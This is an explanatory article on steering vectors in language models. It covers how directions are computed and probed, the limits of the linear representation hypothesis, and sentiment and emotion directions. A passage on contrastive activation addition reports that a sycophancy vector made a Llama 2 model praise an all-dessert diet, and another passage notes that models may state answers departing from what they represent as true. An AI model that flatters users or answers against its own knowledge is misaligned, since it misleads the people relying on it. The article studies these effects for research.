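# Steering directions in language models: dispositions, capabilities and the limits of the linear assumption

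## What a steering direction is and how it is found

Representation engineering is a family of methods for reading and changing what a language model does through the numbers it computes internally. Its simplest tool is the steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to the model's internal state while the model runs, in order to make some kind of output more likely, such as a cheerful reply or a refusal. Steering leaves the prompt and the weights (the parameters the model learned in training) unchanged. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) compares it with the more familiar methods of prompting, which changes the input text, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights.

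*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers, most of them less than a year old at the time. It uses the word "concept" for whatever the researcher wants to control, including behaviours, tasks, entities, pieces of knowledge and personality traits. Researchers cannot tell from the procedure which concepts it will work for.

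### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network, which processes each token's numbers separately.

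An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer for one token. A list of three numbers specifies a point in ordinary space, and a longer list specifies a point in a space with more dimensions. This space has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

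A transformer layer computes an output from the activation it receives and adds that output to the activation. Each token therefore has a running total, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream is the token's original list of numbers plus the output of every layer so far, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream, just as a layer does, and all later layers take the altered total as their input.

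### The recipe

Most steering vectors are computed as a difference of means over contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the property of interest. For cheerfulness, each pair might hold a cheerful and a gloomy answer to the same question. The texts should otherwise match because subtraction keeps every consistent difference between the two sides. If the cheerful answers are also longer, the vector will encode length as well as cheerfulness. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary and answer format among the usual contaminants. To steer a model from the word "treasury" to the word "bank", the researchers used clues for a guessing game, with "money, finance, teller, account" for "bank" and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for "treasury". The shared clues keep the topic constant. The researchers also discarded any pair whose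 lists differed in length by more than two tokens, and only about a quarter of the candidate pairs passed all the checks.

Next the researcher runs the model on every text and records the activation at one layer and one token position, often the last token. A layer near the middle is a common choice. The experimenters in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took theirs at layer 40, which left half the network to act on the change. Averaging the activations within each class and subtracting gives the steering vector:

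v = (average of h⁺) − (average of h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for the activations on the positive examples and h⁻ for those on the negative ones. Some researchers then rescale v to length one. Finally, while the model processes new text, they add a multiple of v to the activation at that same layer:

h′ = h + αv

The steered activation is h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation the model would have had, α is the coefficient and v is the steering direction. A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses that setting as its control run. That study adds αv at every token position, while others add it only at positions after the user's prompt. The direction v stays the same whatever the text is about. This makes sense only if something like the linear representation hypothesis holds, the hypothesis that a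 model encodes high-level concepts as directions in activation space.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has activations of only three numbers, and a researcher has recorded four of them, from two pairs of texts.

| Pair | Cheerful text | Gloomy text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 1) |
| 2 | (5, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 3) |
| Average | (4, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 2) |

Subtracting the averages gives v = (4, 1, 1) − (1, 1, 2) = (3, 0, −1). Suppose a new text has the activation h = (1, 2, 2) at this layer.

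With α = 1, h′ = (1, 2, 2) + (3, 0, −1) = (4, 2, 1).

With α = 3, h′ = (1, 2, 2) + (9, 0, −3) = (10, 2, −1).

The middle number doesn't change, because it is the same in both averages. With α = 1, the point is close to the cheerful average. With α = 3, its first number is twice the largest value in any of the four examples, and its third is negative, which it is in none of them. The later layers therefore receive an input unlike any that the sample texts produced.

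Results from real models match the arithmetic. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered outputs from three small models, covering 150 concepts and a wide range of coefficients. A judge model sorted the outputs into those that lacked the concept, those that showed it in a coherent answer, and those that no longer answered the prompt coherently. As the coefficient α rose, outputs without the concept became rarer and incoherent ones became more common, while the share that showed the concept coherently rose and then fell. The range of coefficients that worked differed so much between concepts that no single setting would work for all of them. For some concepts, a small increase in α was enough to go from no visible effect directly to incoherent output.

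### Probes and optimised vectors

Im and Li (2025) show in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the difference of means is the best single vector for moving negative activations close to their positive partners. It is the v that minimises the average squared distance left after the move, which is the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖² over all pairs. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻), which equals the difference of means. In the example, the pairs differ by (2, −1, 1) and (4, 1, −3), which average to (3, 0, −1), as before. Adding v doesn't move either gloomy text's activation exactly onto its partner. For instance, (1, 2, 1) + v is (4, 2, 0), while the partner is at (3, 1, 2). The theorem covers only the average squared distance between activations, not what the model will write after they are moved.

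A steering direction can also come from a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a property from activations. The probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, and predicts "cheerful" if the result is above zero. Training adjusts w and b so that the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the classes, and a researcher can add αw to the activations instead of αv.

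A probe has to tell the classes apart but doesn't have to move one onto the other. For the four invented activations, the boundary with the widest gap on both sides is where the first number equals 2, so the probe's weights point along (1, 0, 0). The third number gets no weight because its values overlap between cheerful texts (2 and 0) and gloomy ones (1 and 3), even though the averages differ. Im and Li point out that a classifier may find roughly the right direction but give a vector that is much too short or too long. On two of their three models, Fan and colleagues needed coefficients about twenty times larger for probe vectors than for differences of means.

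A steering vector can also be found by optimisation, without averaging activations. The researcher starts with an arbitrary vector, adds it to the model's activations as it runs, and scores the output. Gradient descent then adjusts the vector to improve the score, while the model's weights stay frozen. Other versions search with reinforcement learning. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched for a separate vector for each target sentence, maximising the summed log probability of the sentence's tokens. They found vectors that made a small GPT-2 model reproduce the target sentence almost word for word.

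A vector that encodes one sentence is of little use for steering behaviour generally, and later methods have broader objectives. The method in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) trains a vector to raise the probability of a response that shows the target behaviour relative to one that shows the opposite. Training multiplies the vector by a random coefficient between −1 and 1, according to *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), so the same vector can strengthen the behaviour with a positive coefficient or weaken it with a negative one.

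The first kind of vector is the difference between two average activations, the second separates two classes, and the third is optimised for its effect on the model's output, so there is no reason to expect them to point the same way or steer equally well. An optimised vector that works is weaker evidence about how the model encodes a concept, because gradient descent can find any direction that improves the score, including one that no set of contrast pairs would have revealed.

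### Where the approach came from

Probes are the oldest of these tools. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced them to examine a neural network layer by layer. These probes only read the activations and did not change them. The paper reported that linear separability, meaning that a flat boundary can divide the activations of two classes, increased with depth.

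Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, a simple subtraction method for steering text, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The method needs only a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and "Hate", padded to the same length, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations of a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with a declaration of love. A similar vector made from sentences about weddings turned an unrelated story towards weddings.

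Turner and colleagues demonstrated steering on sentiment and topic, but they also hoped it would bring out more of a model's hidden abilities than prompting does. They suspected that models have abilities no one knows how to elicit, a gap they named the elicitation overhang. In their example, a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians might have the machinery for eloquent mathematics but never produce any, because nothing in its training text combined the two.

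Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named the field and divided it into reading and control. For reading, they gave the model texts that varied in a concept such as honesty or risk, collected the activations, and fitted a linear model to them. Usually that meant taking the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, the direction along which those differences vary most. For control, they added the resulting vector to the activations, subtracted it, or removed the part of each activation that lay along it. They also warned that what works for reading may not work for control. A direction that predicts honesty across many texts shows a correlation, and only changing the activations and checking the output can show whether the direction helps cause honest answers.

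Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced contrastive activation addition, the version that most later work uses as its baseline, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Many papers cite this work under its first author's earlier name, Rimsky. Because one pair of prompts makes a noisy vector, they used hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair asked the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and the other with the letter of the other answer. They recorded the activation at that letter. Wehner and colleagues caution that the vector will partly encode the letter unless the answer showing the behaviour is randomly assigned to A or B.

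The behaviours included refusal and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, a Llama 2 model called the plan a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. Larger coefficients made the text worse, so Panickssery and colleagues kept to a narrow range. The models in these early experiments are long out of date, but Wang and colleagues were still using the same subtraction and addition in September 2026.

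### Dispositions and capabilities

A disposition is a model's tendency to respond in one way when it could also respond in another. For example, a model that can comment frankly on a user's poem but usually flatters has a disposition to flatter. Researchers who measure such tendencies call them propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes a system's propensities, which are what it tends to do, from its capabilities, which are what it can do.

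A capability is the ability to produce a correct or competent result, where the right result depends on the particular problem. In multiplication, for example, 347 × 86 is 29,842, and changing any digit of either number changes the answer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and separates having the capability from displaying it on a given occasion.

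Capabilities and propensities are also measured differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard model of test scores, in which the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharp the transition is, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. But a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. An agent with no aversion to risk gambles recklessly, and one with too much passes up good bets. For propensities, the paper therefore multiplies the first curve by a second one that falls once θ, now the strength of the propensity, passes an upper limit.

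A fixed vector might suit dispositions and not capabilities because the same push towards frankness can apply to every poem, whereas no single vector contains the answers to all multiplication problems. This argument is not conclusive, since the layers after the intervention still process each problem separately, and a constant push could conceivably start a useful computation in them. Test scores are also hard to interpret. Zou and colleagues observe that a model may state a falsehood because it has the facts wrong or because its answer departs from what it internally represents as true. A vector that corrected only the dishonesty would still raise the score. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes a related distinction between latent capabilities, which steering or prompting can elicit, and absent ones, which a model has to acquire through training. The boundary between where steering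 works and where it fails may therefore differ from the one between dispositions and capabilities.

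## Four claims inside the linear assumption

The steering formula h′ = h + αv assumes that one direction can stand for a behaviour in every text. Researchers often justify this by reporting that the model represents the behaviour linearly, but that phrase covers at least four claims. For cheerfulness they are:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Separability | Some weights w and a constant b make w·h + b positive for every cheerful example in a given set and negative for every gloomy one. |
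| Readability | A probe fitted to one set of examples also predicts cheerfulness in examples it has not seen. |
| Steering | Adding αv to the activations makes the output more cheerful and leaves unrelated properties alone. |
| Adding and scaling | A larger α gives more cheerfulness, and adding a formality vector as well gives text that is both cheerful and formal. |

None of the first three guarantees the one below it.

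### Why separability is cheap

Suppose a researcher records 200 activations of 4,096 numbers each, a common size in models with seven or eight billion parameters, and finds a flat boundary that separates the cheerful examples from the gloomy ones. Such a boundary would almost certainly exist even if the researcher had assigned the labels by coin toss, so finding one is not in itself a discovery. If each example has an activation h and a target y of +1 or −1, a boundary exists if some set of weights w satisfies w·h = y for all of them. This is a system of 200 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, which always has a solution if the activations are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

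Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out how far this goes. His counting result applies to p points in N dimensions that are in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^p ways to split the points into two labelled classes. The number of these that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

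C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points stays separable with at least one label for the new point. It stays separable with both labels if the boundary can pass through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one dimension, so C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1).

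When p is no larger than N, the bracket contains every binomial coefficient and adds up to 2^(p−1), so C(p, N) = 2^p and every labelling is separable. For 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, all 2^200 labellings (about 1.6 × 10^60) are separable. The share of separable labellings falls to one half only when p = 2N, which is 8,192 examples in 4,096 dimensions.

The formula can be checked by hand for four points in a plane. If the boundary may lie anywhere, the constant b adds one dimension, so N is 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. When the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no straight line can separate are those that give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

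Real activations are not random points, and they may lie close to a space with far fewer dimensions. This makes the boundary more sensitive to small changes in the activations, but perfect separation is still guaranteed unless some activations are exact combinations of others. A typical set of a few hundred contrast pairs is well within the range where perfect separation carries no information.

### Testing a probe on new data

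The usual remedy is a held-out test, in which the researcher fits the probe on some of the examples and measures its accuracy on the rest. A probe fitted to coin-toss labels can be perfect on its training examples, but it will get only about half of the new ones right. A probe that does much better must have found something that the two sets share.

A probe can pass the test without detecting the property of interest. If cheerful texts are longer than gloomy ones in both the training and test sets, a probe that detects length will pass. A probe may also rely on associations between individual words and labels in the training set.

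*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check on this kind of memorising. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an older, non-transformer language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so to get them right in a new sentence, a probe has to identify the word and remember its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

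A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it learned meaningless labels nearly as well. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked the layers of ELMo differently. The first layer gave higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4), perhaps because it makes the identity of the word easier to read. Even the linear probe memorised most of the random tags, so keeping a probe linear is not enough to establish what it has learned.

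The interpretation of control tasks is open to dispute. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests suggested that the method learned very little. The paper attributes this contradiction to an assumption that activations cannot encode random labels. If a random tag depends only on the word, any probe that can identify the word can learn the tag, and activations usually contain the word's identity. High control accuracy may therefore be due to the activations as much as to the probe.

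Researchers still use control tasks, now tailored to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning, will succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

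### Reading directions and steering directions

A probe that passes all these tests may still not give a good steering vector, because the direction that best separates two classes is generally not the direction along which they differ on average.

Suppose activations have two numbers, and cheerful texts exceed gloomy ones by 1 on average in both. The difference of means is then (1, 1). Within each class the numbers vary independently in a bell curve, with a variance of 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The second number is much the more reliable guide, and the best linear classifier weights it accordingly. It divides each difference by the variance, which gives w = (1/1, 1/0.01) = (1, 100). The cosine of the angle between the two directions is

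(1 × 1 + 1 × 100) / (√2 × √10,001) ≈ 0.71

which is an angle of about 44 degrees. As a reader, the classifier is far superior. With equally common classes, it would mislabel fewer than one example in a million, while a classifier pointing along (1, 1) would mislabel about 16%.

For steering, the ranking reverses. Adding (1, 1) moves the gloomy average exactly onto the cheerful one. A vector of the same length along (1, 100), roughly (0.01, 1.41), barely changes the first number and pushes the second about four standard deviations past the cheerful average, where cheerful texts almost never fall. If the later layers use the first number to produce cheerful words, this push will have very little effect. The angle between the two directions can also grow with the number of dimensions. If there are a hundred numbers, the averages differ by 1 in each, and only one number has the small variance,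 the cosine between the directions drops to about 0.20.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, drew this distinction for brain recordings. They call the classifier's weights a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, and distinguish it from a pattern, which shows where the signal is present. In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1), although the second sensor contains none of the signal. In another example, the classes differ only in the first sensor, yet the best classifier gives the second sensor twice as much weight as the first because the noise in the two sensors is correlated. A surgeon who assumed that large weights show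 where a brain function is located could therefore cut in the wrong place.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to recover the pattern from a linear filter. Multiplying the filter's weights by the covariance matrix of the data gives the pattern, up to scale. This matrix lists how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. In the example with weights (1, 100), multiplying by the variances within each class gives (1 × 1, 0.01 × 100) = (1, 1), which is again the difference of means.

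Using a filter as a steering vector can also disturb other concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives each feature two vectors: a representation vector, which the model adds when the feature is present, and a probe vector, which recovers the feature's value. The paper uses "cat" and "happy" as example features, and the numbers here are invented. If the representation vectors are (1, 0) for cat and (1, 1) for happy, the probe vectors (1, −1) for cat and (0, 1) for happy recover both values perfectly. A text with cat at 2 and happy at 3 has the activation 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3), and the probes return 5 − 3 = 2 for cat and 3 for happy.

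Adding cat's representation vector gives (6, 3), which raises cat to 3 and leaves happy at 3. Adding cat's probe vector gives (6, 2), which raises cat to 4 and lowers happy to 2. So the probe vector reads cat perfectly, but adding it also makes the text less happy. Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading can work even when a feature's two vectors are almost perpendicular. The mismatch disappears if all the vectors have lengths close to 1, but nothing guarantees this in a trained model.

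Steering with the correct pattern can also fail. A property may be easy to read from the activations because the text contains it, but if no later layer uses it to choose words, changing it has no effect. Correctness of reasoning may be an example, since researchers in one experiment could read it but not steer it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that even when steering works on average, its effect varies from prompt to prompt and can reverse on some of them.

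### A formal account of reading and steering

In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch says he soon stopped trying to decide whether the linear representation hypothesis was true and tried to understand what it meant. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three meanings: a concept corresponds to a single direction, a linear probe can measure it, or adding a vector can change it without changing other concepts. They then prove how the three are related at the last step of a language model.

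To predict the next word, the model turns the context x into a final vector λ(x). It also has a fixed vector γ(y) for every word y, and the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Park and colleagues consider concepts with two values, such as male and female, and specify each concept by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as (king, queen) and (man, woman). The concept has a direction γ̄ among the word vectors if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and the differences for all other such pairs are positive multiples of γ̄. It has a direction λ̄ among the context vectors if the same holds for pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,".

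The direction γ̄ measures the concept. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", dividing one probability by the other cancels everything except

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

and the right-hand side is a positive multiple of λ(x)·γ̄. This is exactly the form of a linear probe. It is cleaner than a probe trained on data, however. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a trained probe for French could pick up maleness as well, whereas γ̄ would not.

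Adding more of the direction λ̄ to λ(x) changes the concept, raising the odds of "queen" against "king". It doesn't change the odds of "king" against the French "roi", because λ̄ is perpendicular to the word direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender. The vector used to read the concept belongs to a different space from λ̄, which is used to steer.

Training does not determine the ordinary angles between vectors in either space. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the transpose of A's inverse, changes the angles but leaves all the model's probabilities the same. Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. With their estimate of this inner product, the steering direction λ̄ equals Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, where γ̄ is the reading direction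 and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Haufe and colleagues also use a covariance matrix to convert a reading direction into a steering direction, but theirs describes the activations.

A test of the account on a Llama 2 model covered 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capitals of countries and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts. After "Long live the", adding larger and larger multiples of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

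These results don't cover every concept that people might want to steer. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method requires two-valued concepts that pairs of single tokens can express, and sycophancy has no such pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definitions to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, objects that the perpendicular directions in both papers appear almost everywhere, even where the theory does not predict them.

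The proofs also cover only the last step, where the model converts a weighted sum directly into probabilities. An activation changed near the middle of the network still passes through many nonlinear layers, and no comparable theorem guarantees how the change will affect the output.

### Adding and scaling

A vector that reliably makes text cheerful at one coefficient may have a different effect at twice that coefficient, or when combined with a second vector. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah calls a representation linear if it has two properties that address these cases, and he treats them as the real content of the linear hypothesis. The first, composition as addition, means that the model represents several features together by adding their vectors. The second, intensity as scaling, means that it represents more of a feature by a longer vector in the same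 direction.

Olah wrote the note to correct his own team's earlier definition, which had identified each feature with one direction. It conflated the claim that features add and scale, which he considers much more important, with the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. A feature can occupy several dimensions, like the circle of weekdays in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), and still be linear in his sense if each point on it can be scaled and added to other features.

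The difference-of-means recipe already assumes that the parts of an activation add together. Wendler (2024), in *Steering large language models*, shows this for changing a model's output from Russian to Chinese. Suppose each activation is a language vector plus a remainder for everything else. If the average remainder is the same for both languages, subtracting the averages leaves exactly the Chinese vector minus the Russian one. If language and content do not combine by addition, the subtraction still gives a vector, but that vector depends on which content the researcher included.

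Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it, which limits the effect of increasing α. As α grows, αv becomes much larger than the original activation h, so after rescaling the next layer receives nearly the same input regardless of the text. This may partly explain why Fan and colleagues saw coherent expressions of a concept first rise and then fall as they increased the coefficient.

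### Superposition

Addition also goes wrong when features share dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. They demonstrated it in very small networks. At most N directions in N dimensions can all be perpendicular, so if a model stores more than N features, some must overlap, and changing one alters the readings of others.

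Three steering vectors can each work alone even when no combination of them gives all three behaviours. Suppose three features have vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the model computes each feature's value by projecting the activation onto its vector. The dot product of any two vectors is −½, so adding the first vector raises the first value by 1 and lowers each of the others by ½. Adding the first two vectors raises each of their values by only ½ and lowers the third by 1. Adding all three changes nothing, because the vectors sum to zero.

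By the bound that Garg and colleagues use, a model with 4,096 dimensions can hold about 28,000 directions in which no two have a cosine above 0.1 in absolute value. Raising the limit to 0.2 allows more than 10^17. These small overlaps do little harm in ordinary text as long as only a few features are active at once, but they can add up. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed to read features linearly grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. With a non-linear reader, it is enough for the dimensions to grow in proportion to the number of active features.

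Steering can take a model outside these conditions. Adding αv changes the reading of every feature that overlaps with v by α times the overlap. With an overlap of 0.05 and a coefficient of 10, an unrelated feature moves by 0.5, and thousands of features may move at the same time. This would explain side effects and garbled text at high coefficients, but the calculation alone doesn't prove that overlap causes them in a given model.

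The Bau Lab course page *Geometry of Distributed Representations* contrasts two explanations for why the directions of apparently independent features are not perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* attributes the overlap to superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Park and colleagues instead argue that the ordinary measure of angle is the wrong one. If they are right, some overlaps are harmless, and a steering vector computed with the appropriate measure would avoid the side effects.

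### The strong and weak forms

A separate question is how many concepts have directions. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. Networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions under the weak form, and all or nearly all of them under the strong form. He considers the weak form well supported. The strong form does not follow, however many directions researchers find, because they search for directions with methods that are likely to miss anything stored in another format.

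Smith's main argument against the strong hypothesis is that a system's behavior can reflect knowledge that the system doesn't store as a separate item. A chess program may move knights correctly because of how its parts work together, even though none of them stores the rule. When the chess system AlphaZero ranks one move above another after a long search through possible continuations, the ranking may exist only as the result of that search. Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident, and that a better title would have called the strong hypothesis wrong.

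We can steer a model's sentiment as long as sentiment is one of the features that have a usable direction, which the weak form allows. We would have to assume something close to the strong form to expect a vector for any skill we can name.

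## Sentiment and the target of affect

Sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, is one of the clearest successes of the linear assumption. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) searched for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small, long-outdated models. They also tested whether the models use that direction when judging and continuing film reviews.

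### Finding the direction and removing it

Tigges and colleagues began with one-line reviews built from a template, in which the adjective and the verb were either both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"). They recorded the activation at the adjective and computed a direction in five ways: the difference of means, the weights of a linear probe, the first principal component, the line between two clusters found without labels, and a direction trained to have the largest effect on the model's classification of the review.

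In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine between any two of these directions was at least 0.73, while a random direction had a cosine of about 0.02 or less with each of them. The probe's direction and the difference of means were about 8 degrees apart, although the methods do not guarantee such close agreement.

The direction also worked on texts unlike the template. One version, computed from just 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, gave sensible readings for the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. The readings depend on context. In "You never fail", GPT-2's reading at the word "fail" is negative in the first layers and positive in later layers, once the model has processed the effect of "never". Across 27 examples of negation, the clustering direction showed this reversal in 96% of cases.

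To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues replaced only the part of each activation along it with the value from a text of the opposite sentiment. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, swapping along the optimised direction reversed the verdict on every template review and on 53.5% of real phrases from film reviews. Swapping along the difference of means reversed 81.8% and 17.4% respectively, and a random direction less than 1%. The difference of means therefore finds a direction that affects the model's verdicts, but on real text it reversed only about a third as many as the optimised one. Tigges and colleagues caution that the optimised direction may overfit its dataset or push activations outside their normal range.

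Removing the sentiment direction also had a large effect. The test used real reviews that a larger Pythia model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction at every token and layer cut it to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the result by less than 1%.

When Tigges and colleagues subtracted increasingly large multiples of the sentiment direction, the continuations of an enthusiastic review became steadily more negative and stayed coherent. This is better evidence of steerability than a single striking example because it shows that the coefficient controls how much the sentiment changes.

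Turner and colleagues ran a larger test of activation addition, the method behind their love-minus-hate vector. They gave models film reviews to continue and counted how often the continuation had the opposite sentiment. With Llama 3 8B, steering made a switch in sentiment more likely but did not guarantee it. The share of negative reviews that turned positive rose from 42% to 67%, and the share of positive reviews that turned negative rose from 14% to 27%. Steering also made the continuations of negative reviews less fluent, raising their measure of disfluency from 6.1 to 15.2.

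### How sentiment collects at commas

When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, almost half the drop from removing it everywhere. Commas have no sentiment of their own, but the model had copied the sentiment of the preceding words to them, and later layers read it from there.

Tigges and colleagues examined this more closely with short stories about two people. In one, John loves parties, Mark hates them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The model then has to complete a sentence about how John feels with either "excited" or "nervous". The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured the right word over the wrong one, then replaced activations with those from a story with the feelings reversed, while holding fixed which tokens the model attended to. Replacing the activations at the phrases before the commas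 reduced the model's preference for the right word by 38%, and replacing only those at the two commas reduced it by 37%.

Punctuation became more important as the text grew longer. Replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases when no extra words followed each statement, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 irrelevant tokens in between. A model can thus store John's feeling at one punctuation mark and Mark's at another, both along the same sentiment direction.

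It is less certain whether one direction covers all of sentiment. Tigges and colleagues suspected that the direction they found might split into more specific ones, or might be only the main component that several sentiment tasks share. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this question using pairs of texts that describe the same event with opposite sentiment, and varies how the sentiment is used.

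### Emotion vectors in larger models

Later work extended the method from positive and negative tone to particular emotions. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), the vector for each emotion is the average of the activations for that emotion minus the average over all emotions. Adding these vectors at the last token of the user's message produced the intended emotion in 91.22% of new test cases. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) instead describes a trained steering module that changes which emotion a model recognises in a text. Accuracy exceeded 80% for most emotions in three models but was lower for harder emotions and for languages with less training data.

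The most detailed study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), examines a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word itself. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations on emotionally neutral dialogues varied most, to reduce the influence of unrelated properties.

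The main axis of variation among the resulting vectors was valence, or how positive or negative an emotion is, and it correlated at 0.81 with human ratings. A second axis matched arousal, or how excited or calm an emotion is, with a correlation of 0.66. The vectors also responded to meaning that emotional words did not express. When a cheerful user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol instead of 1,000 mg, the reading for "terrified" rose in the later layers.

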